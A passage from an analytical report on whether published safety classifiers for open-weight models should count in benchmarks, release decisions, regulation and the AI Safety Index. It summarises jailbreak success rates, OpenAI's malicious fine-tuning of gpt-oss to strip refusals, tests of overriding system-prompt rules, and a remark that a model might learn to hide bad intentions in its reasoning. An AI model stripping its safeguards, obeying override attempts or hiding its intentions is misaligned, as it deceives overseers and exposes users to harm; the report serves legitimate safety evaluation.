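| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% → 5.2% | 38.6% → 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% → 1.1% | 45.4% → 4.6% |

Inkling 1T did worse than gpt-oss-120b without the policy and better with it, so the safeguard changed the ranking here too. The policy changed the four models' success at ordinary tasks by about five percentage points at most, and sometimes improved it. But Reflection used a single fixed attack message, and attackers who know about the policy could write a better one.

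Like a classifier, the policy is a system-level safeguard. Someone who downloads Beam and runs it in other software gets the policy only by pasting it in.

### How a hosted filter gets into a model's score

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many testers send their prompts to a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. If the host runs a filter, the tester may record the filter's stock refusals as the model's. Microsoft's serverless deployments, for example, filter by default. A tester who forgot to switch the filter off could publish a score under the model's name that nobody would get by testing the downloaded model.

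Three well-known benchmarks handle this differently. One is AILuminate, from MLCommons, an industry association that develops tests for AI. The official test sends each system 12,000 prompts covering 12 types of hazard and grades it from Poor to Excellent on the share of responses that break the rules. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the results as measurements of whole systems. They tell people who use open models to run "the entire system", including any safety filter the provider supplies. One limitation they list is that they reached some systems through interfaces where developers could have added safeguards.

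The published grades sometimes show the effect of a filter. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists two models from the French company Mistral, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, twice each. Both got Fair through Mistral's interface and Good "with output moderation". The pairs are useful, but the grades are coarse. Fair means between 1.5 and 3 times as many violations as a reference system, and Good means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many, so the improvement could be anything from almost nothing to nearly a sixfold drop. Another entry is labelled "Gemini 1.5 Pro (API, with option)", and readers can't tell from the label what the option does.

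*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) took the opposite view, saying that its benchmark "assumes the model is the entire system". The benchmark has 5,694 prompts on risks named in government regulations and company policies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises it for testing models in isolation from the settings where people use them. But the isolation may have been incomplete, because the testers reached 22 models through various platforms, any of which could have had a filter, and gave full marks for any form of refusal.

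Testers ran AIR-Bench with HELM, Stanford University's software for evaluating language models. HELM also has its own safety leaderboard, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which launched with five benchmarks and 24 models. The names of HELM's test runs don't consistently record filter settings. The name of an AIR-Bench run of Gemini 1.5 Pro (Stanford HELM, 2024) ends in "safety-block-none", apparently because the testers had set Google's filter to block nothing. The name of an early HarmBench run of Gemini 1.5 Flash, also from Stanford HELM, has no such ending, though the testers may have used the same setting.

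This uncertainty also affects open-weight models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), part of the evidence for its AI Safety Index, gives R1 a HELM score of 0.47 on HarmBench. On a 100-point scale, that falls between DeepSeek's own scores of 35.0 without risk control and 89.3 with it. The two evaluations also judged answers differently, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a filter was running.

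HELM is unlikely to settle this question with new tests. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, Stanford put the project into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and plans no new evaluations for its official leaderboards.

### Leaving blocked prompts out of the score

A tester who can't switch off a host's filter can at least avoid crediting the model for what the filter blocks. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the security company Superagent carried out for the cloud provider, compared three open-weight models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its stated rule was to exclude from the score any prompt that a provider blocked before the model received it, and to report that prompt separately. This happened to three prompts sent to Kimi K2.6, out of more than 2,500 test items.

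*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, also excludes blocked prompts from its refusal rates and lists how many were blocked for each model.

The rule is better than counting blocks as safe answers, but it doesn't give the score the weights would get on their own. Suppose a host blocks 20 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 64 of the other 80.

- If the tester counts blocks as safe, the score is 84%.
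- If the tester leaves them out, it is 64/80, or 80%.
- If the tester ran the weights without the filter, it could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on how many of the 20 blocked prompts the model would have refused.

If the tester reports blocked prompts separately, readers can work out this range. The range is tiny when three prompts are blocked, but if hundreds are, the tester should find another host or run the weights directly.

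The rule also works only when the tester can see the block. A provider could rewrite or weaken a reply without notice. According to Ubicloud, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with a hidden safeguard that degraded some answers, then reversed the decision and apologised.

This question matters for the study's main finding. On standard benchmarks, Opus 4.8 scored 95 out of 100, and the open models scored between 79 and 94. When an AI agent invented new attacks adapted to each model, Opus 4.8 scored 90 and the open models scored between 35 and 58. The testers suggest that Anthropic's filters explain most of the gap, but they say this is an interpretation they did not measure. They cite Anthropic's own test of its classifiers, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If they are right, the study mostly compared a filtered system with unfiltered models. They also propose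 building guardrails for open models as a next step, so they have some stake in this explanation.

### The case for each score

Results from testing with the classifier off apply to every unmodified copy of the model. Testing this way also prevents a developer from improving its score with a filter so strict that no deployer would use it. This is the right test for someone who wants to know how the model behaves when nobody adds safeguards, but it doesn't show the worst case, because anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with Llama models.

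The argument for leaving the classifier on is that many people use models through services with filters, and testers nearly always test closed models with filters on. If a tester compares R1 without filters to GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, part of the difference may come from OpenAI's filters. Meta also recommends running Llama 4 with protections such as Llama Guard, so a test without them measures a setup Meta advises against.

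Testing only the weights could also encourage developers to train in more refusals, which deployers can't easily adjust. When Reflection trained Beam, one stage of safety training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, and a later stage partly reversed both changes. A deployer who runs a website for crime novelists can switch off a classifier's violence category, but would have to retrain the model to remove similar refusals from the weights.

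These arguments concern different users, and testers can serve both groups by publishing both scores. Readers need both to estimate the result for any mixture of deployers. If half of the jailbreak attempts on R1 went through DeepSeek's risk control system or something equally good, 45% of all attempts would get an unsafe answer. The figure would be 78% if only a tenth did, and nobody knows the real share.

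Producing the second score takes little extra computation, because the tester can save the model's replies from the first run and pass them through the classifier afterwards instead of generating them again. Testers should report the classifier's version, its threshold, and whether it checked prompts, replies or both, since those choices made a big difference for Llama 3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, similarly recommends reporting how testers accessed a model separately from how it behaved.

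Each of the two scores also needs a false refusal rate. A filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, because AIR-Bench rewards every refusal. HELM Safety checks for excessive caution with XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, some harmless but dangerous-sounding and others unsafe, according to Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*. But the leading models now score between 0.92 and 1.00 on several of HELM's tests, and all six models with an XSTest score in the Future of Life Institute's table got at least 0.95, so XSTest no longer separates them well.

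Testers also have to say which harmless prompts they used. Beam failed to answer 18.5% of the harmless requests in Reflection's own safety test, which included borderline questions on sensitive subjects. It refused or deflected 3.4% of 100,000 real prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. A developer could quote either figure as the model's false refusal rate, and a classifier would seem to block a much larger share of harmless requests if it were tested on the borderline questions instead of ordinary conversations.

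## Do developers and official guidance count the classifiers as risk mitigation?

Developers and official guidance mostly treat classifiers as protection against accidents and unskilled misuse, and don't rely on them to stop someone from using an open-weight model to cause a catastrophe. The clearest example is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025. Before deciding whether to release the model, OpenAI tested it without a filter, trained away its refusals, and then tried to make it as dangerous as possible.

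### OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI took this approach because, once the weights were public, attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass its refusals or to cause harm directly, and OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access.

OpenAI therefore asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry. High is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It answered no to both questions.

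No classifier contributed to either answer. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard twelve weeks later, and an attacker would have had no reason to run it anyway. The model's refusals didn't contribute either, because OpenAI had removed them for the test. If a model stays below High under these conditions, the case for releasing it holds even if every safeguard fails.

OpenAI can reason differently about its hosted products because it can apply safeguards to every request on its own servers. It had already treated one of these products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and its framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from High models.

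### Making the model as dangerous as possible

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had judged their releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. The paper points out that this is flawed because a determined attacker can change the released model.

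The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not build a comparable model from scratch. It then did what such an attacker might do:

1. The team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on general tests.
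2. For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while solving problems. The training data included laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had planted errors for gpt-oss to find.
3. For cybersecurity, the team trained a separate version on 264 hacking exercises, in which the model has to break into a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
4. The team compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

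On one biology test, the refusals had to be removed to measure how much gpt-oss knew. The test consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts.

The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average across these, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

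The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. Without hints, no model completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

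The study also found no clear benefit from one safeguard in the training data. In addition to filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets. The team removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. OpenAI therefore could not claim that the reduction had made gpt-oss safer. This doesn't refute the *Deep Ignorance* results, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing every hazardous document.

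### How strong is this evidence?

The test is much more informative about severe misuse than a refusal score, but it only estimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. Attackers can also keep improving their methods for years after release, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. One reviewer, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), states that it looked at the fine-tuning method and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, so its involvement shouldn't count as an endorsement of the release.

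The comparison with other open models is the more debatable part of OpenAI's case. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss was generally ahead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI's own comparisons found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Its claim that gpt-oss would add little therefore depended partly on models that two Chinese companies had just released.

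If every developer reasons this way, open models could become dangerous in small steps. Suppose ten releases each score two points higher on a biology test than the best open model before it. Each adds little, but the tenth scores 20 points higher than the best open model before the first release. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk, so the comparison with the High threshold matters more.

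They expect that even small open models may eventually reach High, and that developers will then need new approaches. Their examples are methods that stop people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. They don't suggest publishing a classifier as a solution.

Later events support OpenAI's assumption that people would remove the refusals. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

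### What OpenAI tells deployers to add

OpenAI gives external safeguards a larger role in ordinary use. It writes that some developers and businesses "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around its own hosted models. It called the gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems around gpt-oss and decide how to keep them safe.

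A filter could help with requests about non-violent illicit activity. In the card, OpenAI reports testing the model on a deliberately difficult set of conversations resembling those in its products. In this category, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the hosted o4-mini. If a company that downloads gpt-oss added a filter that caught half of the unsafe replies, the model's failure rate in this category would fall from about 31% to 15%.

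Deployers could instead rely on written instructions to the model, but gpt-oss follows these less reliably than o4-mini when a user tries to override them. In one test, the instructions told the model not to output a particular phrase unless a secret condition was met, and users tried to trick it into outputting the phrase anyway. gpt-oss-120b resisted 78.0% of the time and o4-mini 91.7%. OpenAI warns that instructions may therefore prevent fewer jailbreaks in gpt-oss, and notes that deployers can fine-tune the model to resist the jailbreaks they encounter.

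OpenAI chose not to train objectionable content out of gpt-oss's reasoning, since a model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions. This lets deployers monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the reasoning can also contain language that violates OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI tells deployers not to show it to users without filtering, moderating or summarising it, and a classifier could do some of the filtering or moderation.

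All this is advice to deployers. OpenAI's conclusion about severe risks would stand even if none of them followed it.

### Meta counts a filter only where it will run

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it presented Llama Guard 3 as part of its "system-level safety approach". Meta still advises deployers to filter all inputs and outputs, but it is more cautious about filters in the document that governs its release decisions.

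That document is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The framework names LlamaFirewall, a set of tools that Meta uses to detect attacks such as prompt injection, but doesn't mention Llama Guard.

Meta first rates a model's risk without safeguards. It rates a model "high" if the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, and will deploy such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, listed "Do not release" as the measure for a high-risk model. Under the new rule, a good enough safeguard can justify a release, so it matters much more which safeguards count.

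For chemical and biological risks, Meta accepts refusals by the model, the system around it, or both. It tests these refusals against the attackers each kind of deployment would face. For a hosted model, these are people who send prompts and try jailbreaks, and for an open-weight release, Meta also considers people who can train the model further.

Meta gives an example of a passing score on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support the development of biological weapons. The model or system must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of adversarial attacks. Meta may raise these thresholds if the way it deploys a model increases the risk.

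Suppose a model responds safely to 60 of 100 such requests on its own, and a classifier blocks harmful replies to 25 of the other 40. The table shows how the plain 80% threshold would apply, assuming fine-tuning leaves the model with only five safe responses.

| How people use the model | Safe responses | Reaches 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, classifier on | 85 | Yes |
| Downloaded weights, no classifier | 60 | No |
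| Downloaded weights, refusals removed | 5 | No |

The hosted service passes only with the classifier. The classifier doesn't change the result for the downloadable model, even if Meta publishes the same classifier on the same day.

Few current safeguards could pass a test against someone who retrains the model, so in practice Meta can probably justify an open-weight release only if the model rates moderate or lower before any safeguards. For such releases, Meta also trains the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss.

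Meta lists classifiers among its system-level safeguards against cyber misuse, along with strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity checks and logging. It re-tests a dangerous model with whichever of these are "available for the given deployment scenario". These safeguards all require someone to run a service. Meta can publish a classifier for other companies to use, but it can't limit how many requests people send to models on their own computers.

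Outsiders have had trouble checking how Meta applies its rules. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) complained that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its framework, which then required no disclosure. In the framework's second version, Meta promises to publish a report for every frontier release, open or closed, with evidence that its safeguards are adequate. It also promises an update when a closed model becomes open, as Muse Spark did in October 2026. A rater can use these reports to see whether Meta's safety case relied on a filter that downloaders don't have to run.

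### Google and Mistral

Google's public descriptions of ShieldGemma are more about content moderation than release decisions. Most of the harms it targets would not lead a company to withhold a model's weights, so ShieldGemma's existence is weak evidence that Gemma is safe to release.

Mistral shows the risk of giving too much credit for moderation tools. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of dangerous capabilities. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the model's capabilities in depth and left most of the filtering to deployers. OpenAI's work is more useful for assessing biological weapons risk, because a moderation tool doesn't show what the model can do without it. A company building a chatbot for teenagers might reasonably prefer the moderation tool.

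### How the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework fits together

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI seems to contradict itself about classifiers. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, but they later list guard models as a mitigation and cite the release of a classifier as an example of best practice. These statements are easier to reconcile if one separates severe misuse from ordinary use.

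The claim about safety training comes from a passage on how much risk remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with safeguards from both the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
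- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

To place a model in a zone, the developer has to consider what a hostile person could do with the weights. That person won't install a guard model, so it makes sense to leave guard models out of the assessment.

Even for severe misuse, the claim is too narrow, because data filtering also still applies after release. Tse and colleagues themselves call it one of the most durable defences. A more accurate claim would be that a private attacker faces only the safeguards in the weights.

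Tse and colleagues' list of mitigations covers a wider range of people. They repeat the AI Security Institute toolkit's assessment that guard models are easy to disable but help against accidents and unskilled misuse, so this isn't a second independent opinion.

For example, a guard model on a school's homework assistant counts as a mitigation for the pupils, but it doesn't change the model's zone if the zone depends on criminals who run the same model privately.

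Tse and colleagues make the remark about best practice in a passage on documentation. Their example is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released with a technical report, benchmarks and weights. They recommend this kind of documentation because it helps outside researchers examine a system. Their praise is for transparency, so a rater shouldn't cite the passage as evidence that Qwen3Guard makes Alibaba's other models safer.

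The framework also recommends stricter limits for open models. A capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be unacceptable in a downloadable one, because the host can filter requests and close accounts. There would be much less reason for the stricter limits if publishing a filter reduced risk as much as running one.

Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026 instead of publishing the weights immediately. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. During the hosted stage, a developer can run its own filters and learn what people try to do with the model, but it loses that control once the weights are out. Z.AI helped write the framework, so it is presenting its own release as a good example, but the sequence is sensible for any model whose risks are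 still uncertain.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code that explains how to meet those duties. According to the European Commission, companies that sign the code can show compliance by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods.

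The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm, and not to companies that build systems with those models. But providers should consider the software and wider system around a model when they assess and reduce its risks, so a classifier can be relevant even if it comes in a separate file.

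Providers who sign the code commit to safeguards that keep systemic risks acceptable throughout a model's life. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse and phasing in access. The firm adds that providers must consider whether safeguards could be circumvented and weigh that possibility against criteria for acceptable risk that they set in advance. This standard is hard for an optional classifier to meet, because people who run the weights privately can leave the classifier out.

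Signatories also recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" how effective their safeguards are. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of dangerous requests in tests. A company that runs a closed model and sends every request through the classifier can sample its traffic to check whether the 90% holds in use. A company that publishes its model and the same classifier for download can repeat the tests, but it doesn't know whether 80% or 2% of dangerous requests go through the classifier.

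The second company can still mention the classifier in its safety case. But to show that systemic risk is acceptable, it would probably need evidence that holds without the classifier, such as the results of malicious fine-tuning.

Özcan and colleagues read the code similarly. They say it acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release, and encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks. A developer who explains which classifier and settings to use, and what the classifier misses, would help with both documentation and informing downstream users.

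Some duties can also pass to people who modify a model. Tse and colleagues note that under the EU's rules, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider. This might discourage a European company from removing safeguards from a powerful model and selling the result, but it is unlikely to deter someone who uploads a modified copy anonymously.

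### Guidance from the United States and China

American guidance has been less specific about open weights. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, was voluntary and could apply to open-weight models, but that no enforceable federal framework covered their release. In March 2026 NIST published a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. Tse and colleagues cite it to support their point that developers have no central place to observe how people use downloaded weights. For the same reason, developers cannot measure how many people use their classifiers.

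TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and inform users of the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. A developer could partly meet the last request by telling deployers that the download has no filter and that they need to add one. Publishing a classifier without that explanation would do less, since many users might not realise they were responsible for installing it.

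Tse and colleagues report that Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, also divides responsibility among model providers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application developers, and that each group can do different things to reduce risk. A model provider can publish a good classifier and explain how to use it. A hosting service can switch it on for thousands of customers at once, and an application developer can adjust it for a particular audience.

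## What credit do existing ratings give the classifiers?

Existing ratings of AI developers give little visible credit for publishing a classifier. The main example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. In its evidence on open-weight releases, the Institute mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard in half a sentence and leaves out the classifiers that Meta, Google and Alibaba have published.

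### How evidence becomes a grade

The Institute's staff collect evidence about each company and sort it by indicator. For the July edition, they stopped collecting on 3 June. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company one letter grade for a whole domain, such as Current Harms or Safety Frameworks, though not every expert grades every domain. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

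The Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decides how much each one matters. A published classifier therefore has no set point value. The experts don't grade single indicators, and the Institute keeps each expert's domain grades confidential.

### The indicator on fine-tuning

gpt-oss-safeguard appears under "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. The indicator concerns whether a company stops people from removing built-in safety measures by fine-tuning. The Institute separates fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where the company's filters stay on, from the release of weights, where users can disable everything "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place". The table shows what the Institute recorded in July.

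| Company | Flagship model's weights | Other open weights listed | Notes a lack of tamper-resistant safeguards? | Classifier named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected | None | No | None |
| OpenAI | Protected | gpt-oss, gpt-oss-safeguard | No | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Google DeepMind | Protected | Gemma | No | None |
| Meta | Protected | Llama | Yes | None |
| xAI | Protected | Grok 1 | Yes | None |
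| DeepSeek | Released | None | Yes | None |
| Z.ai | Released | None | Yes | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Protected | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series | Yes | None |
| Mistral | Released | None | Yes | None |

The Institute records that OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard and that the model supports custom safety policies. The Institute gives no accuracy figures for it and no estimate of how many deployers use it. Google's entry mentions Gemma 4 but not ShieldGemma, and Alibaba's entry lists two series of Qwen models but not Qwen3Guard. Meta's entry mentions Llama 4 Maverick but not Llama Guard, even though Meta recommends running Llama 4 with it.

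It is debatable whether a classifier belongs under this indicator. gpt-oss-safeguard isn't built into gpt-oss and doesn't stop anyone from retraining that model. The Institute says that the Current Harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes", and publishing a tool that deployers may or may not install isn't an outcome. But the Institute's shorter summary of the indicator refers to fine-tuning that disables "important safety mechanisms or filters", and fine-tuning the main model leaves a separate classifier intact. Either reading is defensible, but the Institute should apply the same one to every company, either by adding the three missing classifiers or by removing OpenAI's.

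The notes on tamper resistance are uneven too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, noted that OpenAI's and Google's open-weight models had no tamper-resistant safeguards. By July that note had disappeared from both companies' entries, but it remained in those for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss had not changed, and anyone could still retrain it. A reader comparing the July entries could easily conclude that OpenAI and Google had solved a problem that the other companies had not.

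The most likely explanation is ordinary editing. In December, the Institute cited Hugging Face for gpt-oss and Gemma. In July, it cited OpenAI's and Google's own web pages instead, and whoever rewrote the two entries may have dropped the old note. This could also be how gpt-oss-safeguard was added.

Meta's evidence has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute lists the weights of Meta's flagship model as protected, but two pages later, under an indicator on user privacy, it lists them as available for private hosting. The flagship's weights were available in December, when it was Llama 4 Maverick, but not in July, when it was the closed Muse Spark. Meta has since released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, so the next edition will need new entries anyway.

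Neither 2025 edition named a classifier under this indicator. The December edition may have omitted gpt-oss-safeguard because OpenAI released it only ten days before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, but Llama Guard had been available since 2023. In the summer edition, the Institute gave Google's and Meta's open models the same note about tamper resistance and mentioned no external safeguards for either.

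### Could a mention change a grade?

OpenAI's grade for Current Harms rose from C- in December to C in July, and Meta's fell from D+ to D-. Classifiers probably had little to do with either change. Between the two editions, the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and it used results for newer models. Two experts also left the panel and one joined. In their published remarks on the domain, the reviewers discuss benchmark scores, deaths and self-harm linked to chatbots, sexualised images and military contracts, but they don't mention released classifiers.

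By a rough calculation, a mention of Qwen3Guard could move Alibaba ahead of Z.ai in the overall scores. Suppose the experts weigh the nine indicators equally, and all raise Alibaba by one full letter on this indicator after learning about Qwen3Guard. Alibaba's domain score would rise by 1/9, or 0.11, and its overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.02. The increase is tiny, but Alibaba scored 0.87 overall, just behind Z.ai's 0.88.

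The indicator may count for more in Meta's case. The Institute had no results for Muse Spark on any of the domain's four benchmarks, which left the experts with five indicators. If they weighted those equally, raising this one's grade by a letter would add 0.2 to Meta's domain score and 0.03 to its overall score. Meta would stay in fourth place, because its overall score of 1.32 is far from the scores of the companies above and below it.

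Both calculations are illustrative. An expert who gives letter grades can't add 0.11 to a score, so a mention of Qwen3Guard would either move the grade by a whole step or leave it unchanged. Experts in AI safety may also already know about Llama Guard and take it into account without the Institute's help.

### The benchmarks mostly test other models

Four of the nine indicators in the domain are benchmark results. The Future of Life Institute uses HELM Safety and AIR-Bench 2024, along with two others:

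- TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
- A dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, combines six tests. They include attacks on AI agents, hazardous virology questions that a model should refuse, and attempts to pressure a model into lying.

The Institute uses the results for each company's flagship model. OpenAI's is GPT-5.5 and Google's is Gemini 3.1 Pro, so gpt-oss and Gemma don't affect these scores, with or without a classifier. The flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral do have open weights, and their scores could include the effect of a host's filter, as with the earlier tests of DeepSeek's R1.

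A company can do very well on one of these benchmarks and very badly on another. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max preview had the highest average on HELM Safety, at 0.98 out of 1, but scored 99.5 out of 100 on the virology test, where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.0 on that test and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. A filter that caught only blunt requests might greatly improve a model's HELM score without changing its virology score. An expert who looked mainly at HELM could then give too much credit for protection against ordinary abuse and too little weight to the harms that matter most for catastrophic risk.

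The HELM scores will also be hard to update, because Stanford put the software into maintenance mode the day after the Institute retrieved them. The next edition may need a different benchmark for new models.

### Filters that a company runs itself

Classifiers come up more often in the Index as part of a company's own service. Under "Risk Treatment", an indicator in the Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute assesses whether a company has measures to prevent misuse and accidental harm and keeps checking that they work. Meta's entry lists the system-level safeguards from its framework, including classifiers, and xAI's mentions input and output filters. A classifier that the company runs can satisfy this indicator, but the indicator is poorly suited to one published for others to run, because the company can't monitor it.

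Meta's entry also mentions the Llama Defender program as an example of giving preferential access to people who defend computer systems. This comes closer to credit for sharing protective tools, but it concerns cybersecurity rather than chatbot filtering.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety frameworks, so the Institute instead lists an industry pledge they signed. The pledge asks companies to "adopt appropriate security and safety measures for open-source initiatives". Qwen3Guard would be good evidence that Alibaba had acted on the pledge, but the Institute doesn't cite it there. The pledge may not have helped the companies' ratings much, since one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

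The Institute also sends companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed for this edition. Its questions on external testing, internal deployment and safety practices cover several uses of filters. For example, the Institute asks whether outside testers could use the model with its filters disabled and whether the company filters its employees' use of new models. None of these questions cover whether a company publishes safety tools, how accurate the tools are or who uses them.

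The companies' answers don't fill this gap. Z.ai lists safety classifiers among the responsibilities of its Safety Center, which has more than ten technical staff. OpenAI used the space for additional comments to write about mental health, public policy and security, without mentioning gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is much better evidence about severe risks from open weights, but even that came up only as an aside. Companies were asked in the survey whether they had fine-tuned their current frontier model for dangerous tasks before release. OpenAI answered that it had not for GPT-5.5, then added that it had for gpt-oss. A company that tested its open-weight models thoroughly and its flagship differently could look careless to anyone who read only the first part of its answer.

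In its July recommendations, the Institute doesn't ask any company to publish, improve or promote a classifier. A company that wanted a better grade would therefore have little reason to work on a classifier.

The Index has a precedent for crediting benefits that depend on other people. Under "Supporting External Safety Research", the Institute notes that open-weight releases from Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral give researchers "de facto deep access" to the models. The companies don't control whether or how researchers use that access. By the same reasoning, an expert could give OpenAI or Meta some credit for what a free classifier does for the wider ecosystem.

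### AI Lab Watch and the count of safety research

Another indicator, "Technical AI Safety Research", is the most natural place to credit a classifier. It counts the safety research each company has published. The list of research comes from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that evaluates how AI companies try to prevent catastrophic risks. His data run to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended them to May 2026.

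To be included, a work must be "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". Model weights and software tools can qualify as well as papers. Beyond being plausibly helpful, a tool doesn't have to work well or be used. Each qualifying classifier adds one to the total, whether it screens a billion messages a day or has never been installed.

| Company | Publications counted, 2023 to May 2026 |
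|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 |
| OpenAI | 28 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 each |

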